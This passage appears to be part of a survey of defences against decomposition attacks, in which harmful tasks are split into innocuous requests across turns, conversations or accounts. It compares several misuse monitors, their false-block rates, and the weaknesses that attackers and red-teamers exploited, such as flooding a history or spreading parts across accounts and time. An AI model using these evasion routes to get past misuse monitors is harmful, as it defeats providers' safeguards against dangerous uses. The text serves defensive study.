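A *sequential monitor* rereads the whole conversation after each new message and estimates whether the messages together point to a harmful goal. When the employee asks which lawyers have bookings, the question doesn't look harmful on its own. When the employee later asks about press slots, the monitor can read that question alongside the earlier ones about lawyers and travel. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, points out that such a monitor can call for a review as soon as its estimate passes a threshold, without waiting for the conversation to end.

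Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues designed lightweight monitors of this kind for decomposition attacks and presented them at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The monitors are language models given a written prompt to judge the user's accumulated requests without the assistant's replies. Their test set splits harmful tasks for AI agents into three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven, and marks the request at which the harmful goal becomes achievable.

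*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) used these tasks to compare 17 monitors, including several that follow Chen and colleagues' prompts. Gemma 4, an open model, played the agent and simulated its tools' output, turning 582 harmful and 583 benign lists of requests into full records of an agent at work. The researchers also made harder versions of the harmful records by mixing in benign requests. Most monitors gave suspicion scores from 1 to 10, and the researchers considered only thresholds that flagged at most 10% of benign conversations. The table gives the percentage of harmful conversations flagged, with Gemma 4 as the monitor and the best permitted threshold for each column.

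| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Flagged at any point | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 78.4 | 33.4 |
| Whole conversation | The agent's current action | 94.3 | 43.3 |
| Whole conversation | The intent of all the requests together | 95.6 | 16.6 |
| Quotations that another model selects | How suspicious the quotations are | 93.2 | 49.5 |
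| User and tool messages (one of Chen and colleagues' prompts) | The probability of a harmful goal | 94.4 | 13.6 |

The first two rows show most clearly what history adds. Both monitors judged the agent's actions, and reading the whole conversation instead of one message at a time raised detection from 78% to 94%. The single-message monitor probably did so well because the agent in these records eventually does something openly harmful. In one example, it sends a deceptive email, collects people's passwords and forwards them to the attacker. In a decomposition attack where the attacker combines the answers without the agent's help, no single message would be that revealing. History might then matter more, but it would also contain weaker evidence.

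A 10% limit on false alarms is generous. With attackers as rare as they are, honest users would account for nearly all the flags.

The last column of the table covers timing. Pramod and colleagues define a harm window that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the goal. Nearly all the flags that missed the window came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no damage themselves. The percentages are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same conversations they used for scoring. Choosing them on separate data lowered the timing scores by about 12 points on average.

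An early flag still stops the attack, so a provider might not mind it. But a monitor that reacts to preparation may be reacting to the subject of the conversation, and could also flag honest users who are preparing something. Of 21 early flags the researchers examined, one came before the conversation contained anything harmful.

The monitors also handled refusals poorly. The researchers wrote alternative endings in which the agent declines the first harmful step, so the user gets nothing harmful. With most of the models they tried, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations. These flags are mistakes if they are used to block answers, since the model has already withheld the answer, but a refused attempt may be a good reason to look more closely at an account.

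These percentages may not hold for real conversations. A single model wrote every agent message and tool reply, and AI models marked where each harm window opens. When two models marked the same 40 conversations, they chose the same message in 67.5% of them.

### Blocking the answer that completes the task

Chen and colleagues' monitors judge what the user asks, but how much an attacker gains depends on the answer. If the employee asks about press slots, they learn little from a reply that the communications team hasn't booked any, but a reply that the team has booked early Monday may give them the last piece of information they need.

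*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes TurnGate, a monitor that reads each draft answer along with the conversation so far, and passes or blocks the answer before the user receives it. *THRD* (2026) describes a defence that checks each answer after delivery and uses the result at the next turn. Its rationale is that one partly helpful answer rarely completes a harmful task, but a check after delivery cannot block the answer that does.

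TurnGate tries to find the *closure turn*, which Shen and colleagues define as:

*t\** = the first turn *t* at which Suff(*xₜ*, *g*) = 1

Here *g* is the harmful goal, and *xₜ* is everything up to turn *t*, including the draft answer. Suff equals 1 if a capable person could achieve the goal with the information in *xₜ*, and 0 otherwise. A benign conversation has no closure turn. Blocking before *t\** cuts off a user who doesn't yet have enough information to do harm, and blocking after it lets the attacker finish. TurnGate doesn't receive the goal as input, so it has to infer from the conversation whether there is one.

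Shen and colleagues generated training data by having an automated attacker question a commercial model in pursuit of 400 harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity. The attacker adapted its questions to the answers and abandoned unproductive lines of questioning. An AI judge determined when the attacker had learned enough, and that point was the conversation's closure turn. The same system also pursued 400 benign goals that involve similar technical terms. It held 20 conversations per goal, or 16,000 in total.

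Shen and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the correct decision at each turn. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for passing answers before the closure turn and for blocking at it. They penalized the model for missing the closure turn, blocking a benign conversation, or blocking early, with a smaller penalty for early blocks closer to the closure turn. The table gives results on goals absent from the training data. The first column is a percentage of benign conversations, and the others are percentages of harmful ones.

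| Monitor | Benign, blocked | Harmful, blocked at closure | Harmful, blocked earlier | Harmful, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 16.6 | 41.4 | 40.9 | 17.7 |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 16.0 | 34.3 | 27.8 | 37.9 |
| Chen and colleagues' monitor, using GPT-5.2 | 35.2 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 41.2 |
| Chen and colleagues' monitor, using Qwen3-4B | 10.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 83.1 |
| Prompted monitor that also reads answers, using GPT-5.2 | 17.4 | 13.9 | 7.3 | 78.7 |
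| Llama Guard 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 99.8 |

TurnGate stopped 82% of the harmful conversations in time, half of them at exactly the right turn. It missed fewer than half as many harmful conversations as Chen and colleagues' monitor running on the much larger GPT-5.2, and it blocked fewer than half as many benign ones.

GPT-5.2 with a simple prompt also read the answers, yet it missed 79% of harmful conversations, so reading the answers cannot explain this by itself. Training on the closure turn seems to matter a lot, but the comparison doesn't include a monitor with the same training and no access to the answers, so we can't tell how much the answers contributed.

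Chen and colleagues' approach looks far weaker in Shen and colleagues' test than in the one by Pramod and colleagues, where it flagged 94% of harmful conversations with a smaller model than GPT-5.2. The tests differ in many details, but one likely reason is that Shen and colleagues chose benign conversations that closely resemble the harmful ones. For the same reason, TurnGate's 16.6% is closer to a false-block rate for people who work in the same subjects as the harmful conversations. A provider shouldn't expect it to block that much ordinary traffic.

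Some of the harmful conversations are also easier to recognise than a true decomposition attack. In an example that Shen and colleagues present in detail, the user openly asks in the third and last question how to apply the earlier answers to a phishing site. An attacker who combines the answers outside the model doesn't need to ask that question.

TurnGate was much less reliable on subjects outside its training. A version trained only on chemistry missed 12% of harmful chemistry conversations and 50% of harmful cybersecurity conversations. One trained only on cybersecurity missed 21% in cybersecurity and 41% in chemistry. A provider would therefore need to train it on examples of each kind of harm it wanted to catch.

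Persistence also helped the attacker. In a live test against TurnGate, the automated attacker could change course after a block, and it achieved 26% of its goals with the smallest allowance of attempts and about two-thirds with five times as many. The other monitors tested did worse, but TurnGate still slows a persistent attacker more than it stops one. A long series of blocks is good evidence against a user, but a monitor that judges each conversation separately can't use it.

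### What a new conversation erases

Monitors of this kind lose their advantage when the user opens a new conversation, because they then have only one request and one draft answer to check, which is no more context than a per-query classifier has. The same is true of Anthropic's newer classifiers. If an employee asks about lawyers on Monday, travel on Wednesday and press slots on Friday, each time in a new chat, the monitor never has two questions to compare.

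A provider that stores past conversations can still connect them. But an account may contain thousands of messages, too many for a model to reread at every turn, so the provider has to choose what to keep or look up.

Liao and colleagues propose searching the stored requests for ones that belong with the new request, then having a general-purpose model judge the group. Ordinary text search works poorly here because it finds requests about similar subjects, while the parts of a split task may have little in common, such as a question about a law practice and one about press slots. They therefore trained a very small model to place requests close together if they serve the same task, using pairs of subqueries from the same task as examples.

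They tested the method on reworded subqueries from Chen and colleagues' data. Qwen3-8B recognised 52% of the harmful cases when given one retrieved request for context, and 74% when given five. In both conditions, about 91% of the cases it judged harmful were in fact harmful, although this share would be much lower in real traffic.

Liao and colleagues then hid the subqueries among 50,000 messages from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The top search result belonged to the right task 96% of the time. When they added requests that looked similar but served other tasks, that share fell to 77%. Across all the search methods they tried, the top result was right for 51% to 62% of harmful subqueries in the hardest condition, compared with 88% to 96% of benign ones. Similar-looking requests are evidently a bigger obstacle than the number of messages.

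Search errors can also hurt honest users. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the system might retrieve unrelated requests and combine them into a harmful plan that no user had. Their tests used one pool of requests instead of separating them by account. Searching only the user's own history would at least prevent the system from combining different people's requests.

### Keeping the most suspicious prompts

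Brown and colleagues use a simpler rule for choosing what to keep. They assume the provider can trace each request to the user who sent it, even across separate conversations, and they judge the user instead of individual requests.

Their first version read only the user's most recent requests, fewer than 100, because the classifier can take in a limited amount of text. It worked well when many of those requests were harmful. But newer requests push out older ones, so the classifier no longer sees a subquery from last month, even if it would be revealing alongside today's.

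The second version keeps the requests that look most suspicious, however old they are. Brown and colleagues trained a version of Llama Guard on subqueries to score each request separately, and the 30 requests with the highest scores go into a buffer. A model then reads the buffer from most to least suspicious and decides whether the user is attempting misuse. If so, the provider refuses that user's later requests. In the tests, each user's history contained between 10 and 400 requests, and the buffer kept them all if there were fewer than 30.

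The buffer raised the trained Llama Guard's AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 and that of Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model was worse at judging requests without the buffer but better at finding a pattern among them. Large volumes of benign traffic still lower the buffer's precision, the share of flagged users who are attackers.

An AUC of 0.86 is an improvement, but it would still leave a provider with a difficult choice. Assuming again that the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the monitor would catch about 21% of attackers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest users. At an AUC of 0.79, it would catch about 12%. A wrong verdict also harms an honest user more here, because it affects all their later requests instead of one answer.

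The buffer also has a design weakness. The second model can compare only the requests that the first one selected, and the first one judges each request without context. If a subquery from an account with a long history looks entirely ordinary, it never reaches the second model, which could have recognised its purpose.

### Recording what the user has obtained

Many monitors reduce a history to a single score. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes several that do this for conversations. Isak and Dressman argue that a single score works poorly against decomposition attacks, because nobody knows in advance which ordinary answer will matter later. A login page is harmless until the same user has a misleading email to go with it, and by then a monitor that keeps only suspicious messages may have discarded the page.

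Their alternative, Magnet, records what the user has obtained and ignores the user's stated purpose. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After each conversation, a language model reads only the assistant's outputs and marks each component as present or absent. Magnet counts a component as obtained if it appeared in any of the user's conversations, and flags the user once they have obtained a chosen fraction of the components of any one attack.

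Suppose the firm lists four components of the merger secret: the lawyers' bookings, the executives' trips, the press slot and the bankers' visits. An employee asks about the lawyers in one conversation, the press slot in two others, and the bankers in a fourth:

1000 OR 0010 OR 0010 OR 0001 = 1011

The employee has three of the four components, which is enough to be flagged at a threshold of 75%. Asking about the press slot twice doesn't raise the count, and neither would any number of conversations about lunch. To understand the flag, a reviewer can see which three components the employee has and which conversations they appeared in.

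Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. One judged each conversation separately. The other, a *compressed-history detector*, selects the 20 messages from a user's whole history that most resemble descriptions of attack components, then asks a model for one verdict on all 20. The buffer is similar but ranks messages by a general harm score. Recall is the share of attacks a detector finds, and F1 combines precision and recall into one number. The table gives percentages.

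| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each conversation separately | 96.2 | 44.6 | 61.0 |
| Compressed history | 94.5 | 72.0 | 81.8 |
| Magnet | about 95 | 75.0 | 84.0 |

(Magnet's precision follows from the other two figures.)

Most of the improvement comes from reading more than one conversation, which raised recall from 45% to 72% even with the detector that Isak and Dressman criticise. Magnet's inventory added another 3 points, but this could easily be chance. The set is described as balanced, and if half of the scenarios were attacks, 3 points is about five attacks.

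The case for Magnet therefore depends more on how the detectors perform under harder conditions. Isak and Dressman repeated the messages from one conversation in each of 100 attacks. In theory, this repetition can push other evidence out of a compressed history but can't change Magnet's record.

| Copies | Compressed history, recall (%) | Magnet, recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 73 |
| 5 | 70 | 70 |
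| 10 | 64 | 65 |
| 15 | 71 | 62 |
| 20 | 44 | 66 |
| 25 | 43 | 66 |

The compressed-history detector did about as well as Magnet at 5 and 10 copies and better at 15. It got worse at 20, as expected, since it keeps only 20 messages. Magnet's recall should have stayed constant but varied between 62% and 73%, presumably because the model that marks the components gives different results on different runs. This variation is larger than the 3-point lead in the main test.

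Isak and Dressman also added benign conversations to the attacks, expecting this to weaken the compressed history, but all three detectors held up fairly well. The result was better than Brown and colleagues had with their buffer, possibly because the compressed-history detector already has a description of what to detect.

### Harms that nobody listed

All three detectors in this comparison rely on the same expert list, so they work best against attacks the experts anticipated. The 75% recall comes from Isak and Dressman's phishing and incendiary tasks, which experts had already split, so it applies to known attacks. If an attack isn't on the list, Magnet has nothing to count. Isak and Dressman compare this to antivirus software that recognises known malicious programs by their signatures, which is precise but doesn't generalise to new ones.

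The list can also miss a way to cause a known harm. If an employee can work out the merger from meeting rooms, trips and bankers, but the firm's list omits meeting rooms, Magnet records only two of the four listed components. A narrow protected domain has the same problem, but a mistake is easier to fix in Magnet. Adding a component to the list doesn't block anyone who asks for it, so experts can list common requests that a provider could never refuse outright. They can also check stored conversations against the new list, if the provider keeps them.

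TurnGate and the buffer don't need a list of components, but they depend on their training examples in a similar way. TurnGate missed far more harmful conversations about a subject it hadn't been trained on, and Brown and colleagues trained the classifier that fills their buffer on subqueries from the same kind of attack they tested.

### Professionals who collect the same pieces

An account-level monitor can also mistake a harmless user for an attacker even when it identifies every component correctly. Isak and Dressman give the example of a phishing attack, which requires a form for entering passwords, an email template and instructions for hosting a page. A web developer building a site with user accounts needs all three, and might ask over a few weeks for a login page, a password-reset email and help putting the site online. Magnet would then record a complete set of phishing components.

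The 336 scenarios probably include few such people. The benign ones came from WildChat and from attacks that had failed, so they represent ordinary chatbot users and unsuccessful attackers. We can't tell from a precision of about 95% on that mixture how many web developers, security trainers or chemists Magnet would flag.

The problem grows over time because Magnet never removes a component from a user's record. Suppose the model that reads the conversations wrongly marks each of four components in 0.5% of an honest user's conversations, independently. The chance that the user has at least three of the four is about 4% after 50 conversations and about 91% after 400, so the honest users with the most conversations would be the most likely to look like attackers. A provider could let old components expire, but Magnet would then be worse at detecting slow attacks, which is its main purpose.

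Raising the threshold from 75% to 100% would lower the risk for honest users in this example from 91% to 56%, but would also delay the flag until the attacker had every component. Isak and Dressman scored complete scenarios, so their results don't show how many components an attacker would typically have when flagged.

Isak and Dressman suggest that a provider could weigh evidence of intent as a separate signal alongside the components. This could help the web developer, whose conversations are full of details about a real site. But they also argue that users can easily disguise their intent by claiming an innocent purpose. An attacker can describe a real site too. Magnet is most useful for attacks with at least one component that few professionals need, since a complete set is then rare among honest users. For attacks made entirely of common components, a provider would first have to run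 the monitor on known developer and security staff accounts and count how many it flags.

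## Can subqueries sent from different accounts be connected?

A monitor that checks one account at a time would miss three colleagues who each asked the firm's assistant one question and then compared answers in person. To catch them, the firm would have to compare requests from different people. If its staff ask 5,000 calendar questions a day, there are nearly 21 billion possible groups of three, and only one contains the colleagues' three questions. The firm would also have to find that group before the assistant answers the third question, without delaying everyone else's answers.

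No provider can examine every group of queries. Researchers have narrowed the search by assuming that the subqueries of one task share something, such as a subject or purpose, even when they come from different accounts.

### Clustering suspicious requests

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares live conversations across accounts to try to recognise an attack while it is still going on. The paper cites a case in which attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against thirty targets. Anthropic recognised that operation later, by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

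It handles each new request in up to four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor, which is a language model that reads only the current conversation, gives the request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. A second model turns the conversation into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The system compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster. It adds the request to the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
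4. If there is enough suspicion, a language model reads the current conversation together with the most suspicious earlier ones in the cluster, and allows or refuses the request.

Most requests never reach the fourth step. One trigger is a request that scores high, but not high enough for an outright refusal. The other is a cluster in which suspicion has built up across accounts. For this, the system adds up the *k* highest scores in the cluster and checks whether the sum passes a threshold:

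*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ > *θ*

Suppose *k* is 3 and the threshold is 1.5. If three accounts have scores of 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6, the total is 1.65, so the language model reviews them, although none would have attracted attention alone. The system also requires *k* earlier conversations above a minimum score, so that a single alarming one can't trigger this kind of review. Like the buffer, this design depends on the first score, so a subquery that looks entirely ordinary adds almost nothing to the sum.

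Clustering earlier conversations reduces the computation needed to search them. If the system regrouped all of them whenever a request arrived, it would have to compare every pair, and the work would grow with the square of their number. Comparing only the new request with every earlier conversation takes much less work, but the work still grows with each conversation stored. With clusters, the system compares the request with the cluster centres, so the work depends mainly on the number of centres. For example, 30,000 earlier conversations form about 450 million pairs. Comparing a new request with each conversation takes 30,000 comparisons, but comparing it with the centres of 500 clusters takes 500.

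### Performance in simulated traffic

In the test attacks, a weaker model divided cybersecurity exercises among copies of GPT-5.2, each working in a separate conversation that did not reveal the overall goal. Brown and colleagues hid 50 such attacks among recordings of benign coding and web agents, and repeated the test five times with new benign samples. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

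| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught (%) | Benign conversations refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0 | 2.72 |
| 10 | With clusters, range of settings | 81.1–87.2 | 2.35–3.09 |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55 | 1.47 |
| 100 | With clusters | 65.8 | 1.47 |
| 100 | Ordinary, more sensitive setting | 85.0 | 9.01 |
| 100 | With clusters, more sensitive setting | 85.0 | 4.30 |

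With 100 benign conversations per harmful one, clustering caught about 11 percentage points more of the attacks at the same false-block rate, or the same share of attacks with fewer than half the false blocks. Brown and colleagues report that this advantage narrows as benign traffic grows, but the settings in the table don't show this clearly, since the lead in percentage points is about as large at 100 to 1 as at 10 to 1. Detection does get harder, since catching about 85% of attacks meant refusing roughly 3% of benign conversations at 10 to 1 and 4.3% at 100 to 1. This is probably because each cluster collects more innocent conversations that look slightly suspicious, so the attacker's stand out less.

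Attackers are probably much rarer in real traffic than even in the harder condition, which would make the monitor less useful in practice than the test suggests. If a service had one harmful conversation per 100,000 benign ones, a false-block rate of 1.47% would mean 1,470 wrongly refused conversations for every harmful one. The false-block rate could also be higher for security professionals, whose work resembles the attacks more than most of the recorded benign traffic does.

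The monitor also caught attacks earlier. Brown and colleagues counted the harmful steps an attacker took before the first refusal, and for missed attacks they counted every step. At 100 benign conversations per harmful one, this count fell in the slowest cases from 37.2 steps with the ordinary monitor to 25.4 with clusters. Some of this drop probably comes from missing fewer attacks, because recall also rose from 68.3% to 85%. An attacker may still have much of what they wanted after 25 steps.

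For about 99% of requests, the system took little longer than the ordinary monitor. The rest waited while the language model read the evidence from the cluster, so the delay mostly affected users whose requests, or whose neighbours' requests, looked suspicious.

### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six of the study's authors then red-teamed successive versions of the monitor for two months. They made more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user identities. They could see the suspicion scores and cluster assignments, which a real attacker normally could not.

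An earlier version of the system had two main weaknesses. Parts of one task could look different enough to land in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review because no single cluster held enough evidence. Ambiguous conversations could also stay in a cluster for too long and cause false blocks. Brown and colleagues changed the system to match each request with several related clusters instead of one. They also removed duplicates from each cluster and showed the language model only the most suspicious entries. The results in the table come from this improved design.

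In the red-teaming, the monitor unexpectedly also helped against ordinary jailbreaks. People developing a jailbreak tend to try variations of it from several accounts, and the variations end up in the same cluster. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose at first and then levelled off, even as the conversation grew longer.

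The monitor caught 82% of the 644 sessions in which red-teamers tried to mislead the reviewing language model, and all 29 in which they split a task within one conversation. Neither figure measures how well it catches distributed attacks, which the researchers built it to detect. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who works hard to disguise the parts can still hide evidence and complete some of the task.

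### Searching by purpose instead of wording

Clustering by similar meaning could split the firm's questions about lawyers, travel and press slots into three clusters. Liao and colleagues' search method instead looks for a shared task, and it can cover all users' requests as well as one user's history.

They started with MiniLM, a small open embedding model with 22 million parameters, and trained it on sets of 256 tasks at a time, with two subqueries from each. For a subquery *x* and its partner *x′* from the same task, the training minimises:

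loss = −log( *e*^(*s*(*x*, *x′*)/*τ*) / *Z* )

Here *s* measures how similar two embeddings are, and *τ* is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. *Z* is the sum of the same exponential term for the partner and for the subqueries from the other tasks. The loss is small only if *x* is much closer to its partner than to anything else in the set.

Suppose *τ* is 0.1 and *x* is the question about lawyers' bookings. Before training, *x* has a similarity of 0.2 to the press-slot question and 0.6 to an unrelated question about a lawyer for an office lease. With only these two comparisons, the loss is about 4.0. If training reverses the two similarities, the loss falls to about 0.02. After many such corrections, the model learns which subjects tend to serve the same purpose, and it can apply this to tasks that were not in its training data.

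Liao and colleagues added three rewordings of each training subquery so that the model couldn't rely on particular phrases. They tested the model on 334 new tasks, with 2,005 subqueries in total. The table shows the share of a task's other subqueries that appear among the ten nearest results.

| Model | Parameters | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM before this training | 22 million | 0.691 | 0.530 |
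| Best larger model (Qwen3-Embedding) | 600 million | 0.719 | 0.588 |
| MiniLM after this training | 22 million | 0.766 | 0.649 |

A task has six subqueries on average, so the trained model finds nearly four of the other five when the original wording is kept, and a little over three after rewording. It outperforms a model more than 25 times its size, which suggests that the type of training matters more here than scale.

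As with the top search result, look-alike requests lowered this score more than sheer numbers did. Among 50,000 ordinary chatbot messages, the trained model scored 0.892, and adding five look-alikes from other tasks for every subquery brought this down to 0.763. (The 0.766 in the table comes from a pool of only about 2,000 requests, but nearly all of them were subqueries of other tasks and so easier to confuse.)

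With the look-alikes added, a larger model called Harrier overtook the trained model with a score of 0.844, although the trained model still ranked a correct request first more often. The comparison is slightly unfair to the trained model because Liao and colleagues had used it to choose the look-alikes, which were therefore the requests it was most likely to mistake for correct ones.

The language model that judges the retrieved requests also makes errors. Given five requests, Llama-3.1-8B recognised 76.5% of the harmful cases and wrongly judged 9% of the benign ones harmful. Qwen3-14B wrongly flagged fewer benign cases, 3.5%, but recognised only 58.5% of the harmful ones. A provider could hardly refuse 3.5% of benign requests, and Liao and colleagues present the method as a way to choose cases for closer review.

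### Working without any account information

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes the most extreme version of the problem, in which the provider knows nothing reliable about who sent each request. Its system, also called TwinGate, puts all requests into one shared memory and doesn't use a language model to review the matches.

TwinGate uses two embedding models. The researchers trained the first to recognise shared purpose, much as Liao and colleagues did, but they pulled together only the embeddings of parts of harmful tasks. They used benign requests only to push harmful ones away. Performance collapsed in a version that also pulled related benign requests together. The training examples also include each harmful task in its complete form. Each part has something in common with the complete task, so training moves the parts towards it even when they have little in common with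 each other.

The second embedding model is an ordinary one that compares the literal meaning of requests. When a request arrives, TwinGate first uses this model to search for a nearly identical earlier request and, if it finds one, repeats the earlier decision. Without this step, common questions would match their own earlier copies and be treated as part of an attack. If there is no nearly identical request, TwinGate uses the trained model to search for an earlier request with a similar purpose, and one close match is enough to block the new request. The first part of a new task therefore usually passes, and TwinGate's first real chance to stop the attack comes with the second part.

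The researchers built a collection of 3.62 million requests, including parts of about 8,700 harmful tasks and 250,000 benign ones. On tasks it had not seen in training, TwinGate blocked at least one part of 77% of the harmful tasks, with a false-block rate below 0.2%. The first block came at part 2.65 on average, after the attacker had received one or two answers. Requiring two matches before a block lowered recall to 73%, and requiring three lowered it to 51%.

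The system is fast because both of its models are small. On four graphics processors, it handled more than 1,700 requests per second, compared with about 200 for filters based on models with around 7 billion parameters. Memory is a tighter limit. One processor could hold six million past requests, which a service receiving 1,000 requests per second would fill in 100 minutes. If old requests were then deleted, an attacker who waited longer than that between subqueries might go undetected. TwinGate therefore merges similar old requests instead. In a test with the parts of each task spread as far apart as possible, it kept most of its accuracy when memory had room for only a quarter of the traffic, but accuracy dropped noticeably when there was room for only 15%.

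In a live test, an automated attacker succeeded on about 99% of tasks without TwinGate and 9% with it. The rate rose to 18% when the attacker had a full copy of the trained model and could optimise against it. More attempts did not help, apparently because each failed attempt stayed in the memory and made the next one easier to recognise.

These results come from TwinGate's developers, and the test conditions favoured it. The benign tasks came from general collections of instructions, not from people who needed the same information as the attackers. Sun also led later tests with matched benign requests, in which TwinGate and an adaptation of Brown and colleagues' monitor did far worse. At 1,000 requests per second, even a false-block rate of 0.2% would mean around 170,000 wrongly blocked requests a day.

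### Splitting one attacker and merging strangers

All of these systems depend on a guess about who will combine the answers. Sun and colleagues call whoever can combine them an *access coalition*, which could be one person with ten accounts or three colleagues who share their answers. The provider sees only which requests it can link, so it has to infer the coalition from those links, and it can make two kinds of error.

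A system that links queries can mistake one attacker for several users. If it puts the question about lawyers and the question about press slots in different clusters, neither cluster looks like a plot. The red-teamers caused this error in Brown and colleagues' monitor. Liao and colleagues' search makes it whenever a related subquery falls outside the top ten results, and TwinGate makes it when an attacker spreads subqueries over a longer period than its memory covers.

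Linking queries across accounts can also make unrelated users look like a single attacker. Suppose a personnel officer asks about a lawyer for an employment dispute, a secretary asks when the finance director is travelling, and a press officer checks for a free slot on Monday. A monitor that joins the three requests may classify them as preparations for leaking the merger, even though the three people have never spoken. All three designs apply the verdict to the newest request, so the press officer is refused only because they asked last.

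A provider can reduce either error by adjusting how similar two requests must be before the system connects them, but this makes the other error more common. Sun and colleagues tested a record-keeping policy at both extremes. It missed every attack that used a new account for each subquery when each account had a separate record. When all accounts shared one record, it stopped every attack but refused more than a fifth of the matched benign requests.

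Merging becomes harder to avoid as the pool grows. Suppose a system blocks a request after a single match, as TwinGate does, and the provider wants no more than 0.2% of benign requests to match by chance. If the system searches only a user's own 400 earlier requests, it can tolerate a chance match in about one of every 200,000 comparisons. If it searches six million requests from everyone, it can tolerate only one in three billion. (This treats the comparisons as independent.)

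Ordinary users also coordinate for innocent reasons. Students with the same homework deadline send similar questions in the same week, and a company's scripts may send nearly identical requests from several accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studied a related problem, in which someone uses many accounts to collect a model's answers and train a copy of it. In tests on real chatbot traffic, a monitor for coordinated accounts raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks when 3 or 10 accounts were merely running the same mathematics test, about as often as it did for real copying.

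Khilar also gives a limit for monitors that rely on the requests alone. If an innocent group that behaves exactly like the attackers appears in a share *π* of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in at most a share *α* of weeks, such a monitor can detect at most *α*/*π* of the attacks. For example, if a class with the same homework appears in one week out of five and the provider tolerates false alarms in 1% of weeks, the monitor can catch at most 5% of attackers who imitate the class.

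The monitor worked best when attackers controlled a large share of the accounts it watched. It caught simple copying campaigns, whose 50 accounts made up at least 14% of the total, in 86% to 100% of weeks. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable. A decomposition attack is probably even harder to detect this way, because it may need only a handful of requests, while a copying campaign sends well over a thousand a week.

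The results were much better when the provider already knew some of the accounts. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method found 96% to 100% of the full set, although this test assumed a known campaign size and ideal thresholds. If a provider can link a few accounts through payment details or devices, it may find many of the rest by comparing those accounts' requests with everyone else's.

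## What limits detection when accounts cannot be linked?

A provider that can link a few of an attacker's accounts may find the rest by comparing requests, but it has no such starting point when none of the accounts can be linked. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues published a mathematical analysis of what a monitor can still achieve in this case, and tested ten policies for allowing or blocking requests.

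### Two situations with the same log

In the analysis, an access coalition is a group whose members can combine their answers, and a *linkable group* is the set of requests that the provider can connect to one user through accounts, timing or routing. One person with ten unlinkable accounts is a single coalition with ten linkable groups. Three colleagues who share an office account but never compare answers form three coalitions, though their requests all fall into one linkable group.

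The same log can therefore come from one employee who has three accounts and works out the merger, or from three people who never speak to each other. Any rule the firm applies to the log leads to the same decisions in both cases.

Real attackers may leave clues, such as similar wording or requests sent close together. Sun and colleagues let a monitor use every clue in the log and withhold only who combines the answers. They imagine an ideal defender with the complete history, unlimited computing power and exact knowledge of which piece each request supplies. A monitor with less information can't do better, because the ideal defender could copy the weaker monitor's decisions. Any limit on the ideal defender therefore applies to real monitors that rely on the same log.

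If the ideal defender also knew who combined the answers, it could stop every attack without blocking any honest users. It would wait until a coalition's members lacked only one piece of a harmful task, then refuse to give them that piece.

### The price of stopping a single attempt

Suppose the attacker sends each subquery once and does not try again after a block. Suppose also that the log gives no hint of which request is the attacker's among all the requests for the same piece. Sun and colleagues prove that the ideal defender can then reduce attack success no further than this:

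minimum attack success = max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*)

*B* is the average number of matched benign requests that the provider blocks during one attack. *D* is the number it would have to block to be certain of stopping every protected task. To calculate *D*, we count the matched benign requests for each piece of a task, keep the smallest count, and add up these counts across all the tasks.

Suppose the firm protects two secrets, the merger and an office closure. During one attack, honest staff ask for the three pieces of the merger secret 8, 12 and 40 times, and for the two pieces of the closure secret 2 and 15 times. *D* is 8 + 2 = 10. If the firm accepts one wrongful refusal on average, attacks succeed at least 90% of the time. With five wrongful refusals the minimum success rate is 50%, and with ten it is zero.

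The number of honest requests the firm must block rises in proportion to its chance of blocking the attacker, because the attacker's request is equally likely to be any of the requests for that piece of the task. If eight honest people and one attacker ask about lawyers' bookings, the firm can block the attacker half the time only by blocking each request with a 50% chance, which stops four honest requests on average. The firm blocks the fewest honest requests by choosing the piece that the fewest honest people want.

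The firm should also make one random choice for both secrets, blocking either the chosen piece of each or neither. If it chose separately for each secret, with a 50% chance of blocking, an attacker who needed only one of them, no matter which, would succeed 75% of the time. With a single choice, the attacker would succeed 50% of the time.

In the researchers' data, *D* is 1,998 out of 11,393 matched benign requests. Stopping every attack therefore means refusing 17.5% of these benign requests, the same share that blocking a hitting set would refuse. If the provider may refuse only 1%, or about 114 requests, at least 94% of attacks succeed. More honest traffic doesn't change these percentages if demand for every piece grows at the same rate.

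### When ordinary users come back

The 17.5% figure applies when every ordinary user and attacker uses an account the provider has never seen. It can be much lower if ordinary users return in groups that the provider recognises.

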